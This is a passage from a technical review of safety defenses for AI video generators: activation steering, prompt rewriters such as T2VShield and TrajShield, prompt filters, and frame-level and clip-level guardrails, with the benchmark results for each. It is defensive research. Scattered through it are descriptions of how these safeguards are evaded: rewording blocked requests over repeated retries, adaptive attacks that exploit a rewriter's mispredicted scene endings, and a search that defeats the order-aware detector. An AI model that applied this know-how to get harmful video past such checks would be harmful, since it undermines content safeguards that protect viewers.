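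SafeCA also depends on a jailbreak prompt producing unusual attention. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss harm that is only implied over a long stretch of video. Like SAFREE, it would probably do poorly on the railing clip, whose prompt contains only ordinary words.

### Pushing only as much as needed

REINS pushes every clip with the same strength, whether or not the clip is heading toward something unsafe. Its direction is also fixed, regardless of what the unfinished picture contains. *Steering Fields* (Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in image generators by recomputing the direction at every step from the model's own predictions. With this method on FLUX.1, a nudity detector flagged 37% of images from one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 71% without a defense. Strictly, the method is guidance rather than steering, because it changes the model's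 predictions instead of its hidden states. It also needs extra passes through the network.

Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, calculate both the size of the push and its later effects. Their method, LA-LQR, treats every layer at every denoising step as one stage in a long chain. It approximates each stage by a linear rule that predicts how the current state and a push $u_s$ affect the next state. It then looks for the pushes that minimize

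$$J=\sum_s\bigl(\Delta_s^{\top}Q\,\Delta_s+u_s^{\top}R\,u_s\bigr)$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the distance from the target state at stage $s$. Raising $Q$ makes missing the target more costly, and raising $R$ makes pushing more costly. This is a standard problem in control engineering, the linear-quadratic regulator, and its solution has a simple form:

$$u_s=\bigl(\beta_s-v_s^{\top}z_s\bigr)\,K_s v_s$$

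Here $z_s$ is a compressed version of the hidden state, $v_s$ is the direction of the concept, $v_s^{\top}z_s$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and $\beta_s$ is the target level. The matrix $K_s$, computed beforehand, accounts for how later layers will amplify or weaken the push. If the target is 10, the push is six times as strong at a level of 4 as at a level of 9. There is no push at 10, and above 10 the push reverses direction.

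Compression makes this practical. For a 41-frame clip, the hidden state at one layer of the largest Wan 2.1 model contains about 88 million numbers, so the matrix relating one stage to the next would take up more than 30 petabytes. Hong and colleagues keep only 64 directions, which they find from 20 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the unsafe concept. This shrinks the matrices to 64 by 64, and matrices calculated on one prompt work well enough for others.

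In the main tests, LA-LQR reads the patches but steers the text embeddings used in cross-attention. Steering the patches alone caused visual artifacts more easily. Both test models sampled in four steps, so the method does not need the long schedules that many guidance methods depend on.

GPT-4o judged whether each clip showed the prohibited content. On T2VSafetyBench prompts with Wan2.1-14B, steering lowered the average violation rate from 36.9% to 14.6%, compared with 26.1% for SAFREE. On SafeSora prompts with HunyuanVideo-1.5, the rate fell from 31.5% to 12.2%. The rate for sexual content fell most, from 43.8% to zero on HunyuanVideo, while the rate for terrorism fell only from 32% to 24%. For T2VSafetyBench prompts whose danger lies in a sequence of actions, the rate fell from 10.9% to 7.3%, or from six clips to four out of 55, too few to show that steering helps with this kind of harm.

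The lower violation rates came with larger changes to the scene. Hong and colleagues measured these changes by having GPT-4o describe each clip with and without steering, then scoring how similar the two descriptions were. On Wan, the score was 0.61 for LA-LQR and 0.67 for SAFREE, and for scenes of gore it fell to 0.41 with LA-LQR. The researchers argue that removing harmful content has to change the description, which is fair, since a defense that does nothing would get a perfect score. But on HunyuanVideo, the share of animal-abuse clips with substantial movement also dropped from 96% to 59%, so some clips may have become safer partly because they had less movement. Hong and colleagues did not test harmless prompts.

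### Preparation and remaining unsafe output

| Method | Needed beforehand | Unsafe clips, without → with defense |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | 500 generated clips, a safety classifier, and a test of which layer and strength work best | 49% → 26% (SafeSora), 75% → 54% (SafeWatch-Bench), means of nine models |
| SafeCA | Attention statistics from about 64 harmless prompts, and jailbreak prompts for choosing layers | 52% → 23% (Open-Sora), 62% → 28% (CogVideo) |
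| LA-LQR | 20 prompt pairs for each kind of harm, and precomputed matrices for every layer and step | 37% → 15% (Wan2.1-14B), 32% → 12% (HunyuanVideo-1.5) |

LA-LQR reduced the number of unsafe clips by about 60%, SafeCA by about 55%, and REINS by 46% on SafeSora and 28% on SafeWatch-Bench. The studies used different generators, prompts and judges, so these percentages do not reliably rank the methods.

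LA-LQR had an advantage in these tests because Hong and colleagues prepared a separate controller for each kind of harm and tested it on prompts of that kind. A service does not know in advance which kind of harm a prompt will involve, so it would have to guess or run several controllers together. Those controllers might interfere with each other, as the safety terms did in the guidance experiments by Xiang and colleagues. REINS uses one direction for all categories and SafeCA compares every prompt with harmless ones, so neither has this problem.

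An operator concerned mainly with one concept can get better results by preparing for it specifically. EraseSAE trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method identifies the features for nudity, uses them to locate nudity at each step, and applies negative guidance only to those parts of the frame. Wang and colleagues reduced the nudity rate from 28.3% to 2.6% on CogVideoX-5B and from 68.1% to 7.1% on HunyuanVideo. Training took 30 rounds on eight data-center graphics cards, and an operator would have to retrain the autoencoder to cover a concept it had not learned to separate.

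## Experiments with rewriting prompts and reasoning about them

Guidance and steering require access to the model's internals. A company that offers someone else's generator through an online interface lacks that access, but it can still change the prompt before sending it on. The simplest approach, asking a language model to reword anything unsafe, may achieve very little on its own. In *T2VShield*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried it with LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. About 51% of jailbreak prompts still produced unsafe video, barely fewer than with no defense. Most work on rewriting since then has focused on giving the language model better instructions.

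### How T2VShield rewrites a prompt

T2VShield, which also appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026, takes LLaVA through nine steps. LLaVA first writes down what the prompt literally describes, why its author might have written it and what effect the author wants. It then names a type of risk, such as violence or self-harm, lists the exact words that create it, and plans how to remove, replace or generalize them. After processing some examples, it checks for remaining risk and writes one safe sentence. If the check fails, T2VShield refuses the request.

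The examples come from a pool of 143 safe and 717 harmful videos with descriptions, taken from the SafeWatch dataset. T2VShield finds the harmful descriptions closest in meaning to the user's prompt, then picks the most similar safe video for each one. It measures the similarity of two videos from their descriptions and their frames:

$$\text{sim}=0.7\,\cos(\text{text}_i,\text{text}_j)+0.3\,\cos(\text{image}_i,\text{image}_j)$$

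The rewriter gets pairs of similar examples, one safe and one unsafe, which are more informative than a general instruction to be safe.

None of the nine steps involves predicting what would happen next in the video. If a prompt is dangerous only because of the order of its events, LLaVA may find no unsafe words to list. T2VShield handles timing with a second component, which checks the finished clip.

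This output check examines the whole clip, as well as overlapping pieces of about 15 frames and about 5 frames. For each piece, an image classifier checks for unsafe frames, and a second model writes a description that text classifiers check. T2VShield rejects the clip if either method finds a violation in any piece. The short pieces help it detect brief events, and the descriptions can in principle include a sequence of actions that no single frame shows.

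Checking so many pieces also creates many chances to reject a harmless clip. Even without overlap, an 81-frame clip gives 24 pieces and 48 verdicts. If each verdict were wrong on 1% of harmless pieces, and the errors were independent, T2VShield would reject 38% of harmless clips. The real errors are not independent, because the pieces share frames, and Liang and colleagues do not report how often T2VShield wrongly rejects clips.

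### Results on five generators

The main test used 280 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 20 from each of 14 categories. GPT-4o judged the clips, and people labeled them separately.

| Generator | ASR without → with T2VShield | Same, by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 52.9% → 17.2% | 56.0% → 19.6% |
| CogVideoX | 55.6% → 22.4% | — |
| Pika | 31.3% → 14.7% | 32.3% → 14.2% |
| Luma | 28.7% → 14.2% | 28.1% → 14.9% |
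| Kling | 75.5% → 9.1% | 74.4% → 11.3% |

The last three are commercial services. Human and automatic labels agree closely, so GPT-4o's mistakes are unlikely to explain the improvement.

When the components were added one at a time, the examples reduced the ASR most. The step-by-step instructions lowered LLaVA's ASR from 51.1% to 44.7%, the examples lowered it to 29.7%, and the output check lowered it to 22.4%. The paper attributes these figures to Open-Sora, but the last one matches its CogVideoX result instead, so the label may be wrong. The ASR also depended on the rewriter. It was 33.6% with Qwen, a model with 2 billion parameters, and between 17% and 20% with GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

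T2VShield also lowered the ASR on 50 harmful descriptions from SafeWatch, from 47.8% to 12.3% on CogVideoX and from 49.2% to 16.8% on Open-Sora. This result is weaker evidence that the defense generalizes, because the rewriter's examples came from the same dataset and the paper does not report whether the test descriptions were excluded from the example pool.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. When Liang and colleagues retested T2VShield for the SafeCA study, it lowered the ASR on Open-Sora only to 29.5%, although the undefended rate was almost the same as in the T2VShield study. The two studies share a first author, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. SAFREE's results vary even more. In the T2VShield study, it left the ASR on CogVideoX almost unchanged, at 55.3%, but in the SafeCA study, it greatly reduced the ASR on CogVideo.

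### What the user gets instead of a refusal

When a service refuses a request, users know it and can rephrase or complain. If the service rewrites the prompt instead, they get a clip, which is better if the unsafe part was incidental. In examples from Liang and colleagues, a building with smoke pouring from it becomes an ordinary building, and a frightening clown becomes a friendly one that smiles and waves. Someone making a horror film would have no use for the friendly clown and might not know why the generator had produced it.

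The template makes this kind of loss likely because T2VShield rewrites every prompt that passes its check, including those it labels as free of risk, as a single sentence. A long prompt that specifies the lighting, camera movement and clothing will probably lose some of these details. If the generator has its own prompt rewriter, as Wan does, that rewriter may then replace them with details that the user didn't choose and T2VShield's text check didn't examine.

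T2VShield hardly changed average quality on 300 harmless prompts. The clips matched their prompts about as well as before (CLIP similarity was 0.163 with the defense and 0.158 without it), and their motion was slightly smoother. These averages don't measure whether an individual user got the intended clip. The SafeCA study directly compared harmless clips made with and without T2VShield and found an SSIM of only 0.38, nearly as low as for SafeCA itself. Part of that difference may not matter to users, since even a small change of wording can produce a different clip from the same render seed.

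T2VShield delays each clip by about 17 seconds, which may be acceptable for a service where users already wait minutes, but not for one that streams video live.

SafeCA may offer a compromise for services like these. It can trace unusual attention in an open-weight model to particular prompt words, and an operator can then change those words before sending the prompt to a commercial generator.

### Predicting how a scene will unfold

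*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does account for what happens next. It points out that a prompt often describes only the start of an event, so the generator has to invent the rest. In the paper's example, the prompt describes two men having a heated argument in a parking lot. To make a coherent video, the generator may escalate the argument into a fight that the user never mentioned.

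TrajShield uses a language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, to write out the likely course of events before the video is generated. It first separates the people, setting and visual style from the action. It then divides the action into a start, a middle and an end, filling in whatever the prompt omits, and summarizes what the user is trying to create.

Each of these three states $k$ gets up to three risk scores between 0 and 1. The content score $r^{(c)}_k$ measures whether the state is harmful by itself, and the transition score $r^{(t)}_k$ whether the change from the previous state is an escalation toward harm. The prospective score $r^{(p)}_k$ measures whether the scene would become unsafe if it continued. TrajShield keeps the highest score and finds the first state that exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

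$$r_k=\max\bigl(r^{(c)}_k,\,r^{(t)}_k,\,r^{(p)}_k\bigr),\qquad k^*=\min\{k: r_k>\tau\}$$

If no state exceeds the threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, TrajShield keeps everything before $k^*$ and rewrites the action from there on.

Suppose the user writes that two men argue in a parking lot, one steps closer and the other raises his hands. Each phrase is harmless, but together they lead toward a fight. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.5, the analysis might look like this:

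| State | Content | Transition | Prospective | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: the men argue beside a car | 0.1 | — | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Middle: one steps closer, the other raises his hands | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| End: one shoves the other | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The middle state is the first above 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. TrajShield would keep the men, the parking lot and the argument, and change what follows. In the new version, the men might go on shouting from opposite sides of the car until one walks away. A rewriter that looked only for risky words might change "argue" to "talk", which would remove the conflict the user wanted and still leave one man stepping toward the other.

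The threshold determines how much of the scene TrajShield keeps. At 0.35, the start would already be too risky, leaving no earlier action to preserve. TrajShield also copies the description of people and setting into the new prompt word for word, even though that description may include something unsafe, such as a weapon. Zou and colleagues do not explain how the rewrite would remove such content.

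### How well prediction works

The main test ran TrajShield on 700 unsafe prompts from T2VSafetyBench with six commercial generators: Pixverse 5.5, Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.5 Pro, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. It lowered the mean ASR from 70.2% to 17.75%. On three of the generators, Zou and colleagues also had three people label each clip and compared TrajShield with simpler ways of handling the prompt.

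| Defense | Pixverse | Veo | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 69.4% | 91.6% |
| Keyword blacklist | 63.1% | 59.2% | 83.1% |
| Toxicity classifier | 46.5% | 35.1% | 67.8% |
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 30.8% | 41.9% | 52.1% |
| TrajShield | 16.2% | 15.7% | 19.4% |

Plain rewriting is the most informative comparison because, like TrajShield, it uses a language model to reword the prompt. Clips were unsafe about two to three times as often with plain rewriting as with TrajShield.

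Prediction over time helped about as much with other prompts as with those whose danger lies in a sequence, although it should help most with the latter. Averaged over the six generators, the three sequence categories in T2VSafetyBench fell from 66.6% to 14.3%, and the other 11 categories fell from 71.2% to 18.7%, a reduction of about 52 percentage points in both cases. Writing out the scene may simply make any hidden meaning easier for the language model to recognize.

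Writing out the scene also has a risk. When Zou and colleagues removed TrajShield's rewriting stage on Kling, the ASR for sequences of actions rose to 64%, compared with 28% for Kling with no defense. The paper does not explain this. The generator may then have received the predicted events, including a harmful ending that the original prompt had left open. If so, an operator must ensure that the analysis never reaches the generator without the correction.

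TrajShield defended against most prompts from four attack programs. Two of these programs exploit the way a video unfolds, and they succeeded on more than 90% of attempts against undefended Sora. With TrajShield, the attack success rate stayed between about 6% and 21% for every combination of attack and generator. But the tests did not include an adaptive attacker, because none of the four programs searched for prompts that defeat TrajShield itself. An attacker who knew the method could look for scenes whose likely ending the language model misjudges.

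To test the effect on harmless use, the researchers ran TrajShield on 300 descriptions of everyday activities and found almost no change in the clips' smoothness or in how well they matched the prompts. On Sora, for example, CLIP similarity was 0.715 without TrajShield and 0.716 with it. The researchers do not report how many of these prompts TrajShield rewrote, or how long the analysis took. Everyday activities are also an easy test, because a tense but harmless film scene would be more likely to trigger a rewrite. Users also have the most to lose when such a scene is rewritten.

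### A strong filter and reworded requests

A language model can also refuse a prompt instead of rewriting it. In the streaming study, Cao and colleagues asked a video language model whether each request should be refused. It blocked 366 of 374 openly harmful requests and none of 225 harmless ones, taking 0.04 seconds per request. The eight harmful requests it let through produced no video that the automatic judge flagged. On this test, the filter was better than any defense that examined the video, and it took much less computation.

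The researchers then had the same model reword the 366 blocked requests and resubmit them, with up to eight attempts for each. Only 8 requests got past the filter after one attempt, but 91 did after four and 154 (42%) after eight. Because rewording often removed the harm as well, only 52 of the 154 resulting videos contained harmful frames, or 14% of the original 366 requests. The filter therefore still prevented most of the harm, but a user with an ordinary language model and a few retries could produce some harmful videos.

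The filter had more difficulty with requests that never name the harm. Cao and colleagues wrote three groups of these in advance. Some imply an unsafe situation, some combine harmless clauses into an unsafe whole, and some start harmlessly and then mention an unspecified change. The filter blocked 84 of the 379, or 22%. The paper's figure of 21.8% is for a set of 509 that also includes 130 plainly harmless requests. The filter did worst on the combined clauses, blocking only 8%. The 22% does not reflect much ability to recognize intent, because the filter also blocked 21% of harmless requests about risky-sounding subjects.

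### Harm that the generator adds

Those harmless requests asked for ordinary footage of subjects such as an amateur boxing match or a life drawing class, yet the judge flagged 31 of the 130 videos, or 24%, as harmful. It flagged 2.7% of the videos from everyday requests, which Cao and colleagues treat as its error rate.

A filter cannot sort such videos because it receives only the prompt, which does not determine the video. Suppose a boxing prompt produces a harmful clip for 24 out of 100 render seeds. The filter receives the same text every time, so it gives the same verdict. Passing the prompt lets all 24 harmful clips reach users, while blocking it also removes the 76 harmless ones. A better language model could estimate the 24% more accurately, but it could not identify which seeds produce harmful clips.

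Rewriting can do somewhat better, since it can make harmful clips less likely. TrajShield might add that the boxers wear headgear and stop when the bell rings, which would probably make injuries rarer. However, it predicts one likely course of events from the text, while the generator can produce a different one for each seed. To catch the remaining harmful clips, a defense has to examine the video itself, either during generation or afterward, as T2VShield's output check does.

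## Benchmark comparisons of classifiers for finished video

A service that checks finished clips can run small image classifiers on individual frames or give the frames together to a larger model. Researchers compare these options on labeled videos, and the scores depend heavily on what each study counts as correct.

### From frame verdicts to a clip verdict

A checker that samples frames from a video usually combines several image classifiers, since each covers only some kinds of harm. Q16 uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space. Q16 compares a frame's vector with two learned text vectors, one for morally acceptable pictures and one for morally negative ones, and picks the closer match. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also uses CLIP but compares the frame with a list of 20 concepts, such as nudity and pornography. NudeNet searches the frame for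 exposed body parts and gives each one a confidence score. A detection counts only if its score is above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the tests by Xue and colleagues.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested these classifiers on about 10,000 labeled images, some from the web and some generated by AI. Q16 does not cover sexual content, so researchers often pair it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either one flags it. The pair had an F1 of only 0.665. Stable Diffusion's checker, tested on sexual images alone, scored 0.833 on web images and 0.727 on generated ones. Many of the missed images were in an artistic style, so the drop may be smaller on photorealistic video. Q16's F1 was lower on generated images than on web images for violence (0.612 versus 0.693) but higher for shocking images (0.836 versus 0.630).

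A checker for video also needs a rule for combining the frames. Let $u_t$ be 1 if any of the classifiers flags frame $t$, and 0 otherwise. The checker that Cao and colleagues modeled on existing practice blocks a clip if at least one inspected frame is unsafe. VBench++, a benchmark that scores video generators, requires more than half:

$$\text{any frame: }\sum_t u_t\ge 1\qquad\qquad\text{VBench++: }\frac{1}{N}\sum_t u_t>\frac12$$

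Suppose a four-second clip of 97 frames shows nudity for one second, or 24 frames. The any-frame rule blocks the clip if the checker inspects one of those frames and recognizes the nudity. VBench++ counts the same clip as safe because it needs 49 flagged frames to count it as unsafe. However, a single wrongly flagged frame blocks a harmless clip under the any-frame rule but makes almost no difference under the VBench++ rule.

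Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose the thresholds in *VBench++* by comparing the results with human judgments. Their rule, which counts flagged frames, is reasonable for ranking generators, but a generator with a good VBench++ safety score can still produce clips with unsafe frames. A service that used the same rule would let through most brief nudity and violence. Neither counting flagged frames nor taking the maximum across frames helps with harm that depends on the order of frames, because both ignore that order.

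### How SafeWatch applies several policies at once

Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) trained *SafeWatch*, a video-level guardrail that they presented at ICLR in 2025. They started from InternVL2-8B, a general vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters. An operator gives SafeWatch a written policy for each kind of harm: sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extremism. SafeWatch returns a description of the video, a yes-or-no flag for each policy and an explanation.

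Long policies slow a model down, and a policy's place in the list may affect how much weight the model gives it. SafeWatch therefore processes the policies in parallel. The tokens of each policy can attend to each other, the video and the question, but not to the other policies. Every policy also gets the same position numbers, so the order of the list makes no difference. For six policies of 200 tokens each, parallel processing also cuts the number of comparisons between policy tokens from 1.44 million to 240,000.

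The video itself is the other large cost, because InternVL2 represents each frame with 256 visual tokens. SafeWatch first divides the video into events with a small network and takes a frame from each, since Chen and colleagues found one frame per event sufficient. It then measures how relevant each visual token $j$ is to each policy $i$:

$$r_i^j=\frac{Q_i K_j}{\sum_k Q_k K_j}$$

Here $Q_iK_j$ is the attention score between the policy and the token, and the sum runs over all policies. If a patch showing a knife scores 6 for violence and a total of 4 for the other five policies, its relevance to violence is 0.6. For each policy, SafeWatch keeps only the tokens with the highest relevance. Discarding 90% of the visual tokens reduced performance by less than 1%.

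The training data came from SafeWatch-Bench, a collection of 2 million real and generated videos. Several AI models proposed and debated a label for each event in a video, a stronger model decided whether they had reached agreement, and people checked samples from each batch. This process labeled far more videos than people could have watched, but no person checked most of the labels.

### What SafeWatch's accuracy measures

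The table gives percent accuracy on generated clips by category, and the last row gives the mean for real clips. Llama Guard 3 Vision is an image guardrail. Chen and colleagues ran it on evenly spaced frames and combined all the labels it produced.

| Category | SafeWatch | GPT-4o | InternVL2-8B | Llama Guard 3 Vision, by frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 90.2 | 85.8 | 64.2 | 82.0 |
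| Abuse | 53.3 | 36.3 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Violence | 71.2 | 63.8 | 59.1 | 13.3 |
| Misinformation | 63.9 | 15.7 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| Illegal activity | 76.2 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Extremism | 77.3 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| Mean, generated clips | 72.0 | 44.8 | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Mean, real clips | 72.6 | 43.4 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

SafeWatch was about as accurate on generated clips as on real ones. According to the paper's text, SafeWatch's average was 18% lower on generated clips, but the published results show a drop that large only for abuse.

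The comparison with InternVL2-8B suggests that most of SafeWatch's lead comes from training. InternVL2-8B also reads the frames together, but before fine-tuning its mean was less than 8 points above the frame-by-frame guardrail's. SafeWatch had the advantage of learning the benchmark's categories from the benchmark's own training videos.

SafeWatch's lead also depends on the form of the answer. When Chen and colleagues asked only for a safe-or-unsafe flag and labels, SafeWatch reached 91.4% and GPT-4o 82.2%, which narrowed the lead to 9 points from 27 to 29. This simpler answer is more useful than a full explanation to a service deciding whether to block a clip.

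SafeWatch was more accurate than GPT-4o on three policies that its training data had not covered. It scored 81.8% against 77.0% for child safety, 87.8% against 85.6% for firearms, and 78.5% against 67.3% for road accidents. An operator can therefore add a written policy and expect it to work reasonably well without further training.

SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds per video, compared with 4.3 for InternVL2-8B, 6.3 for GPT-4o, and 23.9 for LlavaGuard-34B, a larger image guardrail run frame by frame.

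### A fast screen and a slow second opinion

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that writes an explanation only for doubtful clips, since most clips do not need one. The guardrail uses Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with a quarter as many parameters as SafeWatch.

The vision-language model processes up to 20 frames, at most one per second, together with the policies in a single pass. A small probe uses the resulting hidden states to assign a probability to each of seven classes, the six kinds of harm and "safe". If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens returns that class. Otherwise, a captioning model describes each frame, and the vision-language model processes the frames again with the captions and probabilities. It then generates written reasoning, followed by a verdict.

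The fast stage takes about 0.04 seconds and the slow stage about 5 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating text. The fast stage classified 67.4% of the validation videos, with 94.9% accuracy, and passed the rest to the slow stage. Generated test clips took 1.76 seconds on average, which implies that about 34% of them went to the slow stage.

Unlike the low-compute screen in the cascade described earlier, which could only pass a clip or forward it, the fast stage of SafeLens can also block a clip by itself. SafeLens can therefore block harmless clips that its slow stage would have passed, so the earlier guarantee for harmless users does not apply.

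Nahin and colleagues tested 535 generated clips, 145 of them harmless:

| Model | Mean accuracy over seven classes | Harmless clips passed | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 73.1% | 87.6% | 0.04 |
| SafeLens, slow stage for every clip | 76.7% | 78.4% | 5.02 |
| SafeLens, both stages | 76.7% | 79.5% | 1.76 |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 90.8% | — |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 90.8% | — |
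| Gemma4-31B | 62.9% | 87.1% | 9.52 |

SafeLens's mean accuracy was 17 points higher than SafeWatch's, but it wrongly flagged 20.5% of harmless clips, compared with 9.2% for SafeWatch. These errors have little effect on the mean because harmless clips are only one of seven equally weighted classes, although they make up nearly all the traffic on a real service. On 1,004 real videos, the gap on harmless videos was smaller, with SafeLens passing 90.5% of them and SafeWatch 95.8%. Mean accuracy on the real videos was 83.7% for SafeLens and 53.4% for SafeWatch.

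The fast stage alone might suit many services better than the complete system. Adding the slow stage raised mean accuracy by 3.6 points, mainly because it detected more abuse and misinformation. But it increased the share of harmless clips wrongly flagged from 12.4% to 20.5% and made processing take about 44 times as long on average. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 can provide some of the benefit in less time. With a threshold of 0.6 on the validation videos, the average time was 0.41 seconds and accuracy was slightly higher.

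Mean accuracy also understates the share of harmful clips that SafeLens and SafeWatch would block. A guardrail gets no credit for labeling a violent clip as abuse, although a service would block the clip under either label. The gap between their blocking rates could therefore be larger or smaller than 17 points.

### Why SafeWatch scored lower, and where it stands

SafeWatch had a mean accuracy of 72.0% on generated clips in its own study and 59.5% in the study by Nahin and colleagues, who attribute the difference to how the two studies count harmless clips. The SafeWatch study included harmless clips in the test for each category, so a model could raise its score for abuse by correctly identifying clips without abuse. For example, a model that catches 30% of violations and passes 90% of harmless clips has an accuracy of 60% in a category split evenly between the two. If harmless clips have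 their own class, the model's score for that category is 30%. Between the two studies, SafeWatch's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 30.4% for abuse and from 76.2% to 23.1% for illegal activity.

Nahin and colleagues also found labeling errors in SafeWatch's training data, only about 6% of which is public. One video was labeled safe despite containing unverified medical claims. They removed examples that seemed to hurt performance and kept about 48,000. Two people then checked 100 of the remaining videos and agreed closely with the labels. This cleaning explains only a small part of SafeLens's lead, since the same system trained on the uncleaned data still reached 73.9%. The test clips also come from SafeWatch-Bench, so mistakes in their labels affect every model's score.

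SafeWatch is no longer the most accurate video guardrail, but it remains a strong baseline. In tests by Nahin and colleagues, it beat the newer OmniGuard-7B, which had a mean accuracy of 47.5%. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a family of guardrails that also cover text, images and audio. Fine-tuning the smaller OmniGuard-3B on SafeWatch's data raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 67.7%, well above SafeWatch, but the fine-tuned model passed only 35.2% of harmless clips. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes another guardrail for all four kinds of input, which does about as well on video as specialized detectors of unusual events.

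*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, August 2026) still used SafeWatch for comparison, but tested it on the material users submit to a generator, not on finished clips. SafeWatch and five other guardrails limited to certain kinds of input caught between 9.7% and 59.6% of harmful requests. These results are little evidence of how well SafeWatch checks finished video. Only 5,500 of the 11,024 requests included a video, so a guardrail that accepts only video could have caught at most half.

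### How often harmful clips pass frame checks

SafeWatch-Bench does not separate order-dependent harm from other kinds. Cao and colleagues measured it using T2VSafetyBench's "sequential action" prompts, each of which describes a harmful action through stages that look innocent on their own. They gave 52 of these prompts, unchanged, to the open-weight generator LTX-Video and made four clips from each. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged each clip from eight frames viewed in order.

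For 17 of the 52 prompts (32.7%), the judge rated at least one of the four clips harmful, but Q16 passed it after checking eight frames. When Q16 checked all 97 frames, the number fell to 13 prompts (25.0%). Of the 208 clips, 26 were judged harmful but passed the eight-frame check, and 20 passed the full check, so scoring twelve times as many frames caught only six more.

These rates measure how easily a user can get such a clip, but not the share of harmful clips that the checker misses, because the 208 clips include harmless ones. The rates also depend on Q16's threshold, which is poorly determined. Across the thresholds that Cao and colleagues considered plausible, the rate for the eight-frame check ranged from 27% to 62% of prompts. Four other generators, including Wan 2.1 and two versions of CogVideoX, gave rates of 29% to 46% with 40 prompts and one seed each, so the problem is not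 limited to LTX-Video.

Cao and colleagues also tried 71 prompts whose harm depends on an implied connection between innocent elements, and none of them produced a harmful clip that passed. In most cases the generator probably failed to show the connection. The rate of such clips across both groups of prompts was 13.8%, and it would presumably be far lower for an ordinary mix of requests.

The alternatives described earlier do little to close this gap. Working from single frames, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 24.1% of a set of such clips, and X-CLIP distinguished clips from their shuffled versions no better than chance (AUC 0.499).

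### A detector that uses frame order

Cao and colleagues then used their judge as a detector. It receives eight frames, like the eight-frame checker, but together and in order. It returns a harm score from 0 to 100, which the study rescales to 0–1. The detector separated harmful clips from shuffled versions of the same clips with an AUC of 0.74, while a checker that scores each frame separately cannot exceed 0.5.

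This result is partly circular, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, because the same judge had selected the clips. A clip entered the test only if the judge scored it highly in its original order, but the shuffled version could have any score. Even a judge that ignored order and scored somewhat randomly would tend to score the originals higher.

Another of their experiments suggests that the detector does respond to order. They rearranged the frames of 64 saved clips in three ways and scored them again:

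| Arrangement of the eight frames | Mean harm score | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.68 | 87.5% |
| Neighboring pairs kept together, pairs shuffled | 0.58 | 71.9% |
| Completely shuffled | 0.51 | 60.9% |
| Reversed | 0.40 | 48.4% |

The detector seems to use the direction of events to some extent, rather than simply reacting to jumbled footage. Of the three rearrangements, reversal lowered the score most, although it leaves every frame next to its original neighbors. If selection were the whole explanation, all three should have lowered the score by about the same amount.

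The detector still flagged nearly half of the reversed clips. In the railing example, it might well block the harmless version, in which the person climbs back to safety. It flagged none of the 64 clips from plainly harmless prompts, but those contained nothing resembling a dangerous action. Cao and colleagues did not measure how many harmless clips the detector would block in ordinary use, and its AUC of 0.74 against shuffled copies does not predict that number. Human viewers distinguished the clips from their shuffled copies better than the detector did, and a search designed to defeat the detector brought its AUC close to 0.5. Later sections cover both results.

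### Choosing between frames and whole clips

Checking individual frames is most useful for harm that is visible in a single frame. On generated sexual content, Llama Guard 3 Vision was within about 8 points of SafeWatch, despite receiving one frame at a time and having no training on the benchmark. On violence, it was 58 points behind. Training accounts for some of that gap, but InternVL2-8B, which also had no training on the benchmark, reached 59.1% on violence by processing the frames together.

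SafeWatch and SafeLens may do worse than a frame checker on very brief events. At one frame per second, SafeLens receives about four frames from a four-second clip, half as many as the eight-frame checker. An event lasting half a second would fall between two sampled frames about half the time. SafeWatch takes one frame per event, and a short generated clip is often a single continuous shot. If SafeWatch's segmentation network treats the whole shot as one event, SafeWatch receives one frame and has no evidence of movement.

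Cao and colleagues did not test SafeWatch or SafeLens on their harmful clips, so it is unclear how many either would catch. A useful test would run both guardrails on the original clips, on reversed versions, and on more closely spaced frames.

Speed and cost used to be good reasons to prefer small frame classifiers. Qu and colleagues found that GPT-4V, the most accurate model in their tests, took 50 minutes and cost about $20 to classify 1,000 images. At that rate, checking all 97 frames of a clip would take almost five minutes and cost nearly $2. The fast stage of SafeLens now processes a sampled clip in 0.04 seconds on a high-end graphics card, so an operator would have time to give it more frames.

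A service could also run both kinds of check, using NudeNet or a similar classifier on every frame and a video-level guardrail on the sequence. This would cover brief nudity and some harms that develop over time. But if the service blocks a clip whenever either check flags it, their false positives add up. SafeLens alone would flag about one in five harmless generated clips if its test-set results held in use.

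None of these visual checks covers sound. Newer generators produce video with an audio track, and a clip of a person talking can look harmless but contain threats or hateful speech. Jiang and colleagues found that even automatic judges that can process sound missed some harm that depended on picture and sound together.

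## Tests on image-to-video generation and real people's likeness

In image-to-video generation, the starting image determines who appears in the clip and where. For example, a photograph can show the model a particular woman in her own kitchen, which a prompt for "a woman in a kitchen" would not specify. The image is a second way to influence the generator, and text filters do not examine it.

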